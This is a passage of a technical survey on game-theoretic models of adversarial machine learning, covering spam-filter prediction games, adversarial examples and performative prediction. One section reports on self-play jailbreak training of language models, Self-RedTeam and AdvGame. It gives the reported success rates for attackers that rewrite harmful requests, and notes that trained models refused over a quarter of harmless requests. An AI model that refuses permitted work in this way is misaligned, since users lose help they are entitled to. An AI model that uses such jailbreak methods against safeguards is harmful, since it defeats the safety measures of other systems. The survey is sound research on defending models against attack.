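An equilibrium exists if each player's parameter set is non-empty, compact and convex, and each expected cost is continuous and quasi-convex in the player's own parameters. A cost is quasi-convex if the parameters that keep it below any given level form a convex set. The plain hinge loss meets these conditions, and averaging it over a Gaussian also removes its corner.

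For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues use Rosen's condition again. Let $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ be the smallest curvatures of the expected penalties, and $\kappa_L$ and $\kappa_G$ those of the expected losses, each in the player's own parameters. Let $R$ be the average of the two players' cross derivatives, and $\chi$ the largest eigenvalue that $RR^\top$ reaches at any pair of moves. If the expected costs are smooth enough, the equilibrium is unique when

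$$(\rho_L\lambda_L+\kappa_L)(\rho_G\lambda_G+\kappa_G)>\chi.$$

Unlike the 2012 theorem, this doesn't require the two losses to have equal curvature. The price is a stricter bound. In the one-message game without randomization, it requires $\rho_L\rho_G$ to be above 0.36, whereas the 2012 argument needs only 0.25. With two or more features, $\chi$ also grows with the size of the allowed moves, so generous limits call for very strong regularization. (Both comparisons are new calculations.)

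A second condition in their supplement directly generalizes the 2012 theorem. It again assumes equal curvature, and it covers Gaussians and other distributions whose centre and spread a player controls. If neither player can randomize, it reduces to the 2012 proof's inequality for the slopes, with every cost factor equal to 1.

The version that Rota Bulò and colleagues tested uses hinge losses and Gaussian distributions, and it has no uniqueness guarantee. Its learner adds an unpenalized constant to every score, so the learner's cost isn't strongly convex. Penalizing the constant would fix this, but they chose not to. They argue that the regularization needed for uniqueness would weaken the simulated attacker or the learner, and so leave a looser boundary around the legitimate mail. Their choice is reasonable for building a robust filter, but without a uniqueness guarantee they can no longer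 argue that a rational sender will play the same equilibrium.

The players in this version also have no reason to randomize. Their costs are convex, and the gradient formulas in the paper show that each player's cost rises with every standard deviation. Both players therefore choose the smallest variances allowed, $10^{-6}$ for the learner's weights and $10^{-3}$ for the data. They randomize only because the variances can't be zero, and the randomness acts mainly as a little extra regularization. Rota Bulò and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

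Their tests used the attacker described earlier, who knows the filter exactly, so there was nothing for randomization to hide. The table compares the randomized filter with the others:

| Task | Data | How the randomized filter did under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 against 3 | 784 pixels per image | about as well as the NSVM |
| Digits, 6 against 7 | 784 pixels per image | about as well as the Invar-SVM |
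| Spam | 1,000 word features from TREC 2007 | better than the SVM and NSVM, as did the Invar-SVM |
| PDF malware | 114 keywords, 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files | better than the SVM and NSVM, as did the Invar-SVM |

On the PDF files, the two more robust filters caught slightly less malware when there was no attack. The researchers wanted to test each method against attacks it wasn't designed for, but they tuned every method's parameters against this same attack on held-out data. The results support the trained filter as a robust classifier, but don't show that unpredictability protected it.

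### Neural networks and the missing pure equilibrium

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, so its score isn't linear in its weights and its loss isn't convex in them. The average of two good weight vectors can be a bad one. Most research on attacks against neural networks uses images. The attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify it.

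Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, model this as a zero-sum game. The defender may choose any classifier with a continuous score, and the attacker may move each image up to a small fixed distance. The attacker maximizes the error rate minus a penalty for either how many images it moves or how far it moves them. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see when the attacker incurs a penalty for each image it moves. It then moves only images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This removes the correctly classified images from the strip beside the boundary, so the defender does better by giving the strip the opposite label. That shifts the boundary, so the attack is no longer the best one.

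In the 2012 theory, a stronger penalty on changing the data helps to guarantee a unique equilibrium. In this game, any penalty, however small, removes the pure equilibrium. Without a penalty, Pinot and colleagues describe a trivial equilibrium for two bell-shaped classes, where the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the best boundary stays where it was. The penalty has a different effect in the two settings because the attacker gains from any reduction in the score under a logistic loss, but only from changing the predicted class when the loss counts errors.

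They also prove that, for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The second member of the mixture is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize, and the paper leaves open whether a mixed equilibrium exists.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answered that question for a zero-sum game without the penalty, where both players may randomize. The lowest risk that the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore always exist, to any desired accuracy. An exact one exists if some mixture attains the lowest risk, which is always true for a finite list of classifiers. They don't prove that the equilibrium is unique, but uniqueness matters less in a zero-sum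 game, because players who choose their strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium with the same value. The newsletter problem therefore can't arise.

In their example, inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and have the label −1. The others have the label +1 and are at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier gives the label +1 only below −½, and the other only above ½. Either alone is always wrong under attack, but choosing between them with a coin flip reduces the error rate to three quarters, because the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0. The advantage of randomizing depends on the learner having only these two classifiers. A classifier that labels everything −1 is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse.

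Meunier and colleagues show that deterministic classifiers do as well as randomized ones if the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex, which matches the argument for prediction games. However, they also cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack.

Both groups tested mixtures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The baseline was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked images. Pinot and colleagues reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55 for their mixture and 0.42 for the baseline. On unaltered images, the accuracies were 0.80 and 0.83. Meunier and colleagues gained only a little over one percentage point, and training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The methods and attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.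 Accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture has no certified accuracy.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the problem finite by listing known attacks and defences. Linear programming then solves the resulting zero-sum game in polynomial time. The solution offers no protection against attacks that aren't on the list.

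### When alternating training misses a robust equilibrium

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, adversarial training may not find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers with a hinge loss and a squared penalty on the weights. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The attacker can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

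Take a feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$:

1. The learner gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attacker shifts it by the full 0.02 against the label, so its average becomes $-0.01y$.
3. The learner retrains and gives the feature a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses its shift, so the average becomes $0.03y$, and the learner returns to a positive weight.

If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on the weights is strong enough, the weights never converge. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts this feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero, and the learner ignores it. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has a pure equilibrium, that its classifier gives no weight to non-robust features, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier. The attack needn't be unique, since changing a feature that the classifier ignores has no effect.

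Their result doesn't contradict the one by Pinot and colleagues, in which the attacker is penalized for changing an image and so leaves it alone if it can't change the classification. Here changes carry no penalty, and under a hinge loss the attacker can gain from them even when the classification stays the same.

In a synthetic test with one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust ones, adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Substituting the worst-case attack into the learner's objective and minimizing the result gave 70% with or without the attack. Adversarial training also did worse when the learner took more steps per round. On handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust with one gradient step per round, but adversarial training became much less robust with two or three. The line search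 for prediction games guards against this by shortening its step when moving all the way to the best replies would overshoot.

### Language models that train against each other

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help it should refuse. Developers usually look for jailbreaks against a fixed model, retrain it to resist them, and repeat. Two projects instead train the attacker and defender together, each learning from play against the other's current version. The defender's policy, the rule that turns prompts into answers, corresponds to the learner's weights. The defender sees each prompt before answering, but neither player sees the other's next policy while updating its own.

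*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, which is based on a zero-sum game. A single model plays both the attacker, which rewrites harmful and harmless requests to mislead the defender, and the defender, which answers them. A separate model judges the result.

Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe, as scored by the reward model. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can guarantee a score of zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be lower. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt and push the equilibrium score below zero, a contradiction.

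The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium or that there is only one. It also assumes the players are separate, but in Self-RedTeam an update that improves the attacker also changes the defender's weights. Unlike the theorem's rewards, the training rewards penalize refusals of harmless requests and include terms for format and for keeping the original request's intent, so the full game isn't exactly zero-sum.

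On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an open model, the training cut the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 74% to 37%. Training against a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 51%. The success rate of an adaptive attack that unfolds over several messages fell only from 76% to 66%, far from the theorem's endpoint.

The fixed-target problem affected the attacker, which used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks when it trained against an unchanging defender. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of its attacks.

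Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate attacker and defender models in a game that isn't zero-sum. They argue that an attacker in a zero-sum game could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Each player's objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model.

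Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a unique equilibrium. They treat each policy as a table in which the player can set every probability separately. The penalty then gives the defender one best reply to each prompt, and they take this reply to be the same whatever the attacker does. The attacker then has one best reply to that defender.

This argument has a gap, because the defender sees only the prompt and not the request behind it. If the attacker could write the same ambiguous prompt for a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best answer would depend on how often the attacker did each. The best answer is independent of the attacker only if the prompt shows whether the request is harmful. Even then, the argument assumes that the defender can set its answer probabilities separately for each prompt, and a real network can't adjust its answer to one prompt without affecting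 its answers to others.

They compared both methods on two small open models. The first three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on fixed sets of prompts, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
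| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 |
| | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 |
| | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 |

AdvGame was safer in five of the six comparisons with Self-RedTeam, but on Llama both methods made the model reject more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

Most of AdvGame's improvement doesn't depend on the attacker learning to attack. On Qwen, the WildJailbreak rate was 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format, compared with 8.5% when it also learned to attack. Other design choices mattered more. The rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them in pairs, and to 49.5% when the current models, rather than running averages of recent ones, generated the training examples.

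### What carries over from the convex theory

An equilibrium still exists if the players choose probabilities instead of weights. A player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, and therefore convex, even when the underlying loss is nonconvex. This makes the result by Meunier and colleagues possible.

Regularization keeps its role as well. Linear costs have no curvature, so uniqueness has to come from a penalty. In a finite zero-sum game, a KL penalty of any strength on both players is enough to satisfy Rosen's condition, because the players' effects on each other cancel, as they do with antagonistic losses. In other games the effects may not cancel, and the penalties may need a minimum strength, as in 2012. (This extension is a new calculation.)

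The 2012 bound has no counterpart for a network's weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the network's output or a squared penalty on its weights. Unless the two units are identical, swapping them at one equilibrium produces another, so no amount of regularization can guarantee a unique weight vector, though the function that the network computes may still be unique.

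The convergence guarantees for line search and the extragradient method don't carry over either. Each player's problem may have several local minima, so training can stop at a pair of networks even though one of them could do much better with very different weights. The Nikaido-Isoda function would reveal this, but computing it requires each player's true best reply.

A practical substitute is to try new attacks on the finished defender, as Paulus and colleagues did with the trained Qwen defender. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests, with ten attempts at each. Two other methods that write readable prompts succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%, so they gave no sign of a weakness that the trained attacker had missed. An attack that uses the model's internals to search for unreadable text succeeded on 25.3%. The KL penalty steers AdvGame's attacker away from such text, so the defender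 had little chance to learn to resist it.

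## Stackelberg models, in which the evader sees the classifier

The finished AdvGame defender could no longer change, which gave the attackers who tested it an advantage that no player in a Nash game has. Spammers have the same advantage over any filter they can download or probe. A Stackelberg prediction game builds this order of moves into training. The learner commits to its weights, and the data generator sees them before changing the data.

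Let $R(w)$ be the set of the data generator's best replies to $w$, meaning the versions of the data that minimize $\theta_G(w,\dot{x})$. The learner solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot{x}\in R(w)}\ \theta_L(w,\dot{x}).$$

The inner maximum matters only if the data generator has several best replies. The learner then prepares for the one that hurts it most. The Stackelberg learner considers only moves that are in the data generator's own interest, unlike a minimax learner, which prepares for the most damaging move possible.

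Under Brückner's assumptions, the learner still needs to know both cost functions. The sender has an easier task than in the Nash game because it needs to know only its own costs and the learner's weights, not the learner's objective.

### Why several equilibria matter less

Brückner and Scheffer point out that the Stackelberg model doesn't need a unique equilibrium, because the sender sees the learner's choice and doesn't have to guess it.

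Take the earlier legitimate message of average length, with $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.25$. It had three Nash equilibria, and the players could end up blocking a message that both wanted delivered. If the learner moves first, its two best weights are about 1.088 and −1.088, and it can pick either. The sender sees whether the filter penalizes long or short messages and writes accordingly. The learner's cost is 0.4245 either way, slightly below the 0.4250 at the better Nash equilibria. (The one-message examples in this section are new calculations.)

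Committing also helps in the spam game with three equilibria, where the learner's cost was between 0.025 and 0.363. A learner who moves first chooses a weight of about 0.683 and has a cost of about 0.022. More generally, if the sender has only one best reply to each filter, the learner never does worse by committing than at a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its equilibrium weight and the sender will reply with the equilibrium message.

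### The one-message game with the learner first

With $x=2$ and $\rho_L=\rho_G=1$, the learner commits to $w\approx0.44$ and the sender replies with $\dot{x}\approx1.70$. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the learner's cost falls from 0.488 to 0.484 and the sender's from 1.25 to 1.18.

The learner chooses a smaller weight than the Nash weight of 0.502 because it takes the sender's reaction into account. At the Nash equilibrium, a small change in the weight would hardly affect the learner's cost if the message stayed the same. But each time the learner reduces the weight by 0.01, the sender restores about 0.008 of the suspicious feature, which lowers the learner's cost by about 0.0013. The learner keeps reducing the weight until this benefit no longer makes up for the weaker filter.

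Commitment can also increase the weight. With the legitimate message, the learner chose 1.088 instead of the Nash weight of 1.048, because it benefits when an honest sender adapts more.

The learner benefits only if it sticks to its chosen weight. Once the sender has settled on 1.70, the learner's best reply is a weight of about 0.506. If the provider keeps retraining on the latest mail and the sender keeps adapting, they end up at the Nash equilibrium, so automatic retraining can remove the advantage of moving first.

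Stackelberg games are a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) maps the model's weights to the leader's move and the resulting data distribution to the follower's reply.

### Why the general problem is hard

The learner's problem is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with another optimization problem among its constraints. Such problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer attribute the main difficulty to limits on the sender's moves, which can make the learner's objective non-differentiable at some points.

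Suppose the sender in the one-message game can't reduce the feature below 1.8. For weights up to about 0.314, the sender's change to the message varies smoothly with the weight. For larger weights, the sender keeps the feature at 1.8, so the learner's objective has a corner at 0.314. The learner's best choice is 0.512, the same as its Nash weight under this limit, because a sender at the limit doesn't react to small changes in the filter. With many messages and features, each limit may or may not bind, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of limits.

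### One number per message

Brückner and Scheffer avoid the corners by letting the features take any values. They also assume a squared transformation cost and a convex, differentiable loss for the data generator. Setting the derivative of $\theta_G$ with respect to message $i$ to zero gives

$$c_{G,i}\,\ell'_G(w^\top\dot{x}_i,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_G}{n}(\dot{x}_i-x_i)=0.$$

The first term is a multiple of $w$, so the change in the message must be one too. Write $\dot{x}_i=x_i+\tau_i w$. The new decision value is then $w^\top x_i+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, and one equation fixes $\tau_i$:

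$$\tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_G}\,c_{G,i}\,\ell'_G\bigl(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\,y_i\bigr).$$

This $\tau_i$ is unrelated to the $\tau$ in the uniqueness bound. As $\tau_i$ increases, the left side rises and the right side never does, because the loss is convex, so the equation has exactly one solution. In the one-message game, the solution is $\tau\approx-0.68$, which gives $\dot{x}\approx2-0.68\times0.44\approx1.70$.

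Substituting these replies into the learner's cost turns the two levels into one:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\bigl(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\,y_i\bigr)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

subject to the equation for $\tau_i$ for every message. With 400 messages from the email provider, 400 numbers replace the sender's 217 million transformed features.

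The theorem allows several emails to share a feature vector, but it requires every possible feature vector to belong to some email, which isn't true of word features. Brückner therefore calls the result a relaxed version of the original problem in his thesis.

The new problem isn't convex, because the decision value contains the product of $\tau_i$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Brückner and Scheffer propose sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a quadratic approximation of the problem. The method finds a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, but that point may be only a local solution.

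For example, suppose the legitimate message is slightly longer than average, with $x=0.2$. The learner's cost then has two local minima. At $w\approx-1.07$, the filter penalizes short messages, the sender lengthens the message, and the cost is 0.397. At $w\approx1.11$, the filter penalizes long messages, the sender shortens the message, and the cost is 0.453. A solver that starts from a positive weight could easily stop at the worse minimum. If the message has exactly average length, the slope is zero at $w=0$, so a solver that starts there stays there, even though that point is a local maximum with a cost of 0.693.

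### Worst-case, linear and logistic losses

Brückner and Scheffer study three losses for the data generator. With logistic loss for the learner and both regularization parameters equal to 1, they give these solutions to the one-message game:

| Sender's loss | Learner's weight | Message sent | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, $-\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.507 | 1.858 | 0.458 |
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{z})$ | 0.436 | 1.705 | 0.484 |
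| Linear, $z$ | 0.407 | 1.593 | 0.503 |

The worst-case loss is the negative of the learner's loss, but the sender with this loss does the least damage here. It gains little by changing a message that the filter already blocks by a wide margin, and it faces the same penalty for changes as the other senders. The name "worst-case" fits better if a fixed limit on the size of the change replaces the penalty.

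The worst-case loss also isn't convex, so the reduction to one number per message doesn't apply. Brückner and Scheffer instead find the most damaging change to each message within a limit and train against it. With the hinge loss, this is a version of the SVM for invariances, the family that includes the Invar-SVM. For a given filter, some limit has the same effect as the penalty, but that limit changes with the filter, so training with one fixed limit may give a different result.

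The linear loss is the simplest case, since its slope is always 1 and every $\tau_i$ is constant. With equal cost factors, the sender lowers every decision value by $\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$, regardless of the message's content. If the learner uses the hinge loss, a spam message must score at least $1+\kappa$ on the old data to avoid a loss, while a legitimate message need only score below $-(1-\kappa)$. These are the constraints of the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor published in 2003 for document classification. The wider margin for spam leaves room for the changes the learner expects. As $\rho_G$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks to zero and the model reduces to the ordinary SVM.

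With the linear loss, enough regularization also removes the problem of local solutions. If a share $p$ of the messages is spam and all cost factors are equal, the learner's problem is convex whenever

$$\rho_L\rho_G\ge2(1-p).$$

This holds for both hinge and logistic losses. Lowering the scores of spam adds convex terms to the learner's cost, and only legitimate mail adds terms that curve the other way, which the penalty on $w$ can outweigh. With equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a product of 1 is enough. (This condition is a new calculation.)

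With the logistic loss, legitimate mail hardly changes, as in NLR. At $\rho_G=4$, Brückner and Scheffer found that each spam message gained an average of 14.6 words and lost 17.6, while legitimate messages gained 1.4 and lost 1.6. At $\rho_G=1024$, each spam message gained less than one word and lost less than one word on average.

### Exact solutions with squared losses

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 that the global solution can be found if both players have squared losses. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 method and improves on it. As in the earlier regression games, $y_i$ is the correct value and $z_i$ is the prediction that the data provider wants. For example, health insurance applicants may adjust what they report to get a lower premium.

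The data provider pays $\gamma$ times the squared size of each change. With $\alpha=\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$, substituting its best reply leaves the learner with

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}-y_i\right)^2.$$

The 2020 method starts with a guess at the lowest achievable loss and checks whether any weights do better. Each check is a non-convex problem, but a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions turns it into an equivalent semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. The method then raises or lowers the guess and repeats the check. In the 2021 tests, this required solving about 30 semidefinite programs.

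Wang and colleagues made the guess a variable, so that one program is enough, and then simplified that program further. Their largest reported speed-up, more than 20,000 times, comes from a problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, where the time fell from 7,496 seconds to 0.37. The 0.37 seconds excludes a matrix decomposition that the method needs first, which took another 0.41 seconds. Including it reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times.

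The decomposition becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a change of variables:

$$\tilde{w}=\frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad\tilde{\alpha}=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The new variables always satisfy $\lVert\tilde{w}\rVert^2+\tilde{\alpha}^2=1$, so they lie on a sphere, where one pole corresponds to infinitely large weights. The change of variables removes the fraction and turns the learner's problem into ordinary least squares restricted to the sphere. The time needed to reach a given accuracy grows almost in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the data.

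For one message with $x=2$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the sphere is a circle and the loss is $(\tilde{w}-1)^2$. The minimum is at $(1,0)$, which corresponds to $w=1$. This is the same weight as in the earlier game with one learner and one malicious message. The data provider halves the prediction at this weight, so the learner needs twice the least-squares weight.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves the sphere problem by alternating two easy steps. One minimizes the quadratic function while ignoring the sphere constraint, and the other moves to the nearest point on the sphere. A running correction brings the two results together. On very sparse data with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, the new algorithm took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for an algorithm from 2022 and 342 for the 2021 method.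 With 90,000 examples, the 2022 algorithm was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the new one.

A point that satisfies the first-order conditions need not be a global solution, although Wei and colleagues argue that it must be. In the one-message example, the point $(-1,0)$ satisfies them and has the largest loss on the circle. If the algorithm starts there with a correction of zero and a penalty parameter of 50, which is within the range they tested, it converges to that point. From most other starting points it doesn't, but other data can create local minima that are harder to escape. In their tests on real data, the results matched the 2021 method's to within one part in 10,000.

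All these methods depend on the squared loss, which is better suited to predicting premiums than to detecting spam. The squared loss penalizes a filter for giving spam a score well above 1, even though such a score makes the classification safer. The game also has no penalty on the learner's weights to guard against overfitting.

### When the sender has several best replies

An optimistic learner assumes that the sender breaks ties in the learner's favour, while a pessimistic one assumes the opposite. Ties can matter when moves are discrete, as in the game where the spammer must write either "refinance" or "remortgage", which has no pure Nash equilibrium when $\rho_L=1$ and $\rho_G=0.1$. If the learner commits to weights of about 0.299 and 0.117, the spammer is indifferent between keeping "refinance" and switching. The learner's cost is 0.606 if the spammer keeps the word and 0.688 if it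 switches. A pessimistic learner can lower the first weight very slightly so that the spammer prefers to keep the word. The learner's cost can then get arbitrarily close to 0.606 but can't reach it.

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop the assumptions that give the sender a single best reply. Their sender chooses a probability distribution and draws new messages from it, rather than editing old ones. They look for a point that satisfies first-order conditions for both levels of the problem, so they may find only a local solution, or a point that isn't a solution.

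Benfield and colleagues prove that best replies aren't unique by giving two settings of the distribution that generate exactly the same message, a tie that can't hurt the learner. More seriously, the adversary usually has no best reply, because nothing limits its choice and it can always move a little closer to using every innocent word and no suspicious ones. The lack of a best reply may partly explain why, as they acknowledge, the results depend heavily on where the solver starts.

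They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages in each of two collections and tested them on later years, using a score that, unlike the F-measure, treats both classes alike. On email, at least one version of their filter beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003, but in the years up to 2001 their filters generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression. On Amazon reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, and at least one version of their filter matched or beat it from 2007. The seven versions differed in how much data the adversary generated, and picking the best one for each year overstates the method's performance.

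To keep the adversary from producing nonsense, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, required each changed message to stay similar to the original. They represented messages as vectors with Google's language model BERT and measured cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A reworded warning about a compromised account had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of random letters had 0.735. Without the limit, the adversary would have chosen the random letters because they evaded the filter better.

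The limit applies only to a vector's direction, so the adversary can multiply every feature by ten without changing the similarity, even if no real email has such a vector. Ties between equally good replies are again harmless, because the adversary's loss on each message depends only on the message's score, and those replies have the same score. In tests on email and Amazon reviews, the new filter beat logistic regression in every period and usually beat the 2011 model, but the plotted results again use the best settings for each year.

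### When the sender moves first

Liu and Chawla (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011) reverse the order, so that the data generator leads and the learner follows. Brückner and Scheffer object that this requires the adversary to reveal, before the learner chooses a model, how the data will change. The learner then only has to train on the changed data.

In the one-message game with logistic losses, a sender who moves first cuts the feature to about 1.56, and the learner replies with a weight of about 0.493. The sender's cost is 1.247, slightly below the 1.252 at the Nash equilibrium but above the 1.18 when the learner leads. The learner's cost rises to 0.503. Both players would therefore prefer the learner to go first.

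The reversed order can still make sense when a provider has time to study new mail before sorting it. In Brückner's example, messages arrive overnight and users fetch them in the morning. The provider has the messages by then but not their labels, so Brückner treats this as a problem of adapting to a changed distribution instead of a Stackelberg game.

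## Whether real evaders fit the Nash or the Stackelberg model

Brückner and Scheffer chose the order of moves to suit the application. A provider making the same choice needs to know what evaders can find out about its filter, whether they change their mail faster than it changes the filter, and whether they look for the best available change. An evader can fit a model in some of these respects but not others. For example, a spammer who downloads a filter can see every weight, as the Stackelberg model assumes, but still only misspell a few words instead of looking for the best change.

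### What the evader knows

Brückner and his coauthors argued for both models. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer objected to the Nash model because a sender may be able to probe the filter. They described spammers who follow "heuristics derived from past experience and experiments with the filter". In 2012, Brückner and colleagues called the Stackelberg assumption of full information usually pessimistic, because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full documentation of their security measures.

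Both objections are right, because each model makes an extreme assumption. Keeping a filter secret stops senders from knowing it fully, but they can still learn something about it by sending test messages. From each test, they learn only whether the message's decision value was positive. This is far too little information to recover 541,713 word weights, but a few dozen tests may be enough to find a version of an advertisement that gets through.

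Secrecy alone doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium either. A sender who can't see the filter has to predict it, which requires knowing how the provider trains it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) make the same point about airport security in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. An attacker who watches the guards needs to know only their strategy, but one who moves simultaneously needs to know what the defender is trying to achieve. They consider this second assumption much harder to justify in practice. Neither model fits a spammer who doesn't know the filter or the provider's objective.

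Korzhyk and colleagues also note that attackers may not bother to gather information when doing so is difficult or risky, for example when the guards are undercover. For a spammer, the difficulty and risk depend on where the filter sits. Spammers can easily test a filter on incoming mail by sending a message to their own mailbox, but they could lose their account by testing a filter on outgoing mail.

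### Retraining can lead to the Nash equilibrium

Providers retrain their filters and spammers rewrite their mail, so over several months neither side simply moves first. Brückner and colleagues suggested treating this as a static game played repeatedly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where such a process leads. Each round has three steps:

1. The provider deploys a filter $w_t$.
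2. Senders respond to it, which changes the distribution of the mail.
3. The provider trains $w_{t+1}$ on the new mail, as if that mail would stay the same.

A filter is performatively stable if retraining it on the mail sent in response to it returns the same filter. If senders always make their best reply, a stable filter and the resulting mail are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the static game. Neither side has to know the other's objective to reach it. If the provider instead chooses the filter that minimizes its loss on the mail that filter would bring about, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum, which they show is the Stackelberg solution.

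Retraining doesn't always settle. The convergence theorem uses three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the weights.
- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the learner's loss, including any penalty, curves upward in the weights.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of that loss can change. (The definition covers changes in both the weights and the data, but the convergence proof uses only the data.)

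If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and the error shrinks by at least the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ per round.

In the one-message game with $x=2$ and $\rho_L=\rho_G=1$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.83, $\gamma$ is at least 1, and the slope changes at most half as fast as the message. The factor is therefore at most 0.42. Near the equilibrium the process is much faster, and each round removes about 93% of the error. (The one-message calculations in this section are new.)

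Retraining can fail to converge even when the equilibrium is unique. In the earlier game with linear losses and $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.1$, the equilibrium is unique, but each round of best replies moves the players further from it. For linear losses and one message, retraining converges only if $\rho_L\rho_G>1$, the same condition that Perdomo and colleagues give.

They also prove that no part of the condition can simply be dropped. With a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. In another example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches ½, and no stable point exists. The spammer choosing between "refinance" and "remortgage" caused the same kind of cycle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) still lists these failures as the limits of plain retraining. *Performative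 Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), however, proves convergence for some non-convex losses by changing the assumption about how the data respond.

Even when the process settles, the stable filter may not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable point and a performative optimum are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. In the one-message game, this bound on the gap between the Nash and Stackelberg weights is about 0.26, and the actual gap is 0.066. But the bound is useful only if $L_z$ is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point has the highest loss of any model once the data have responded, and retraining converges to that point for some values of $\varepsilon$.

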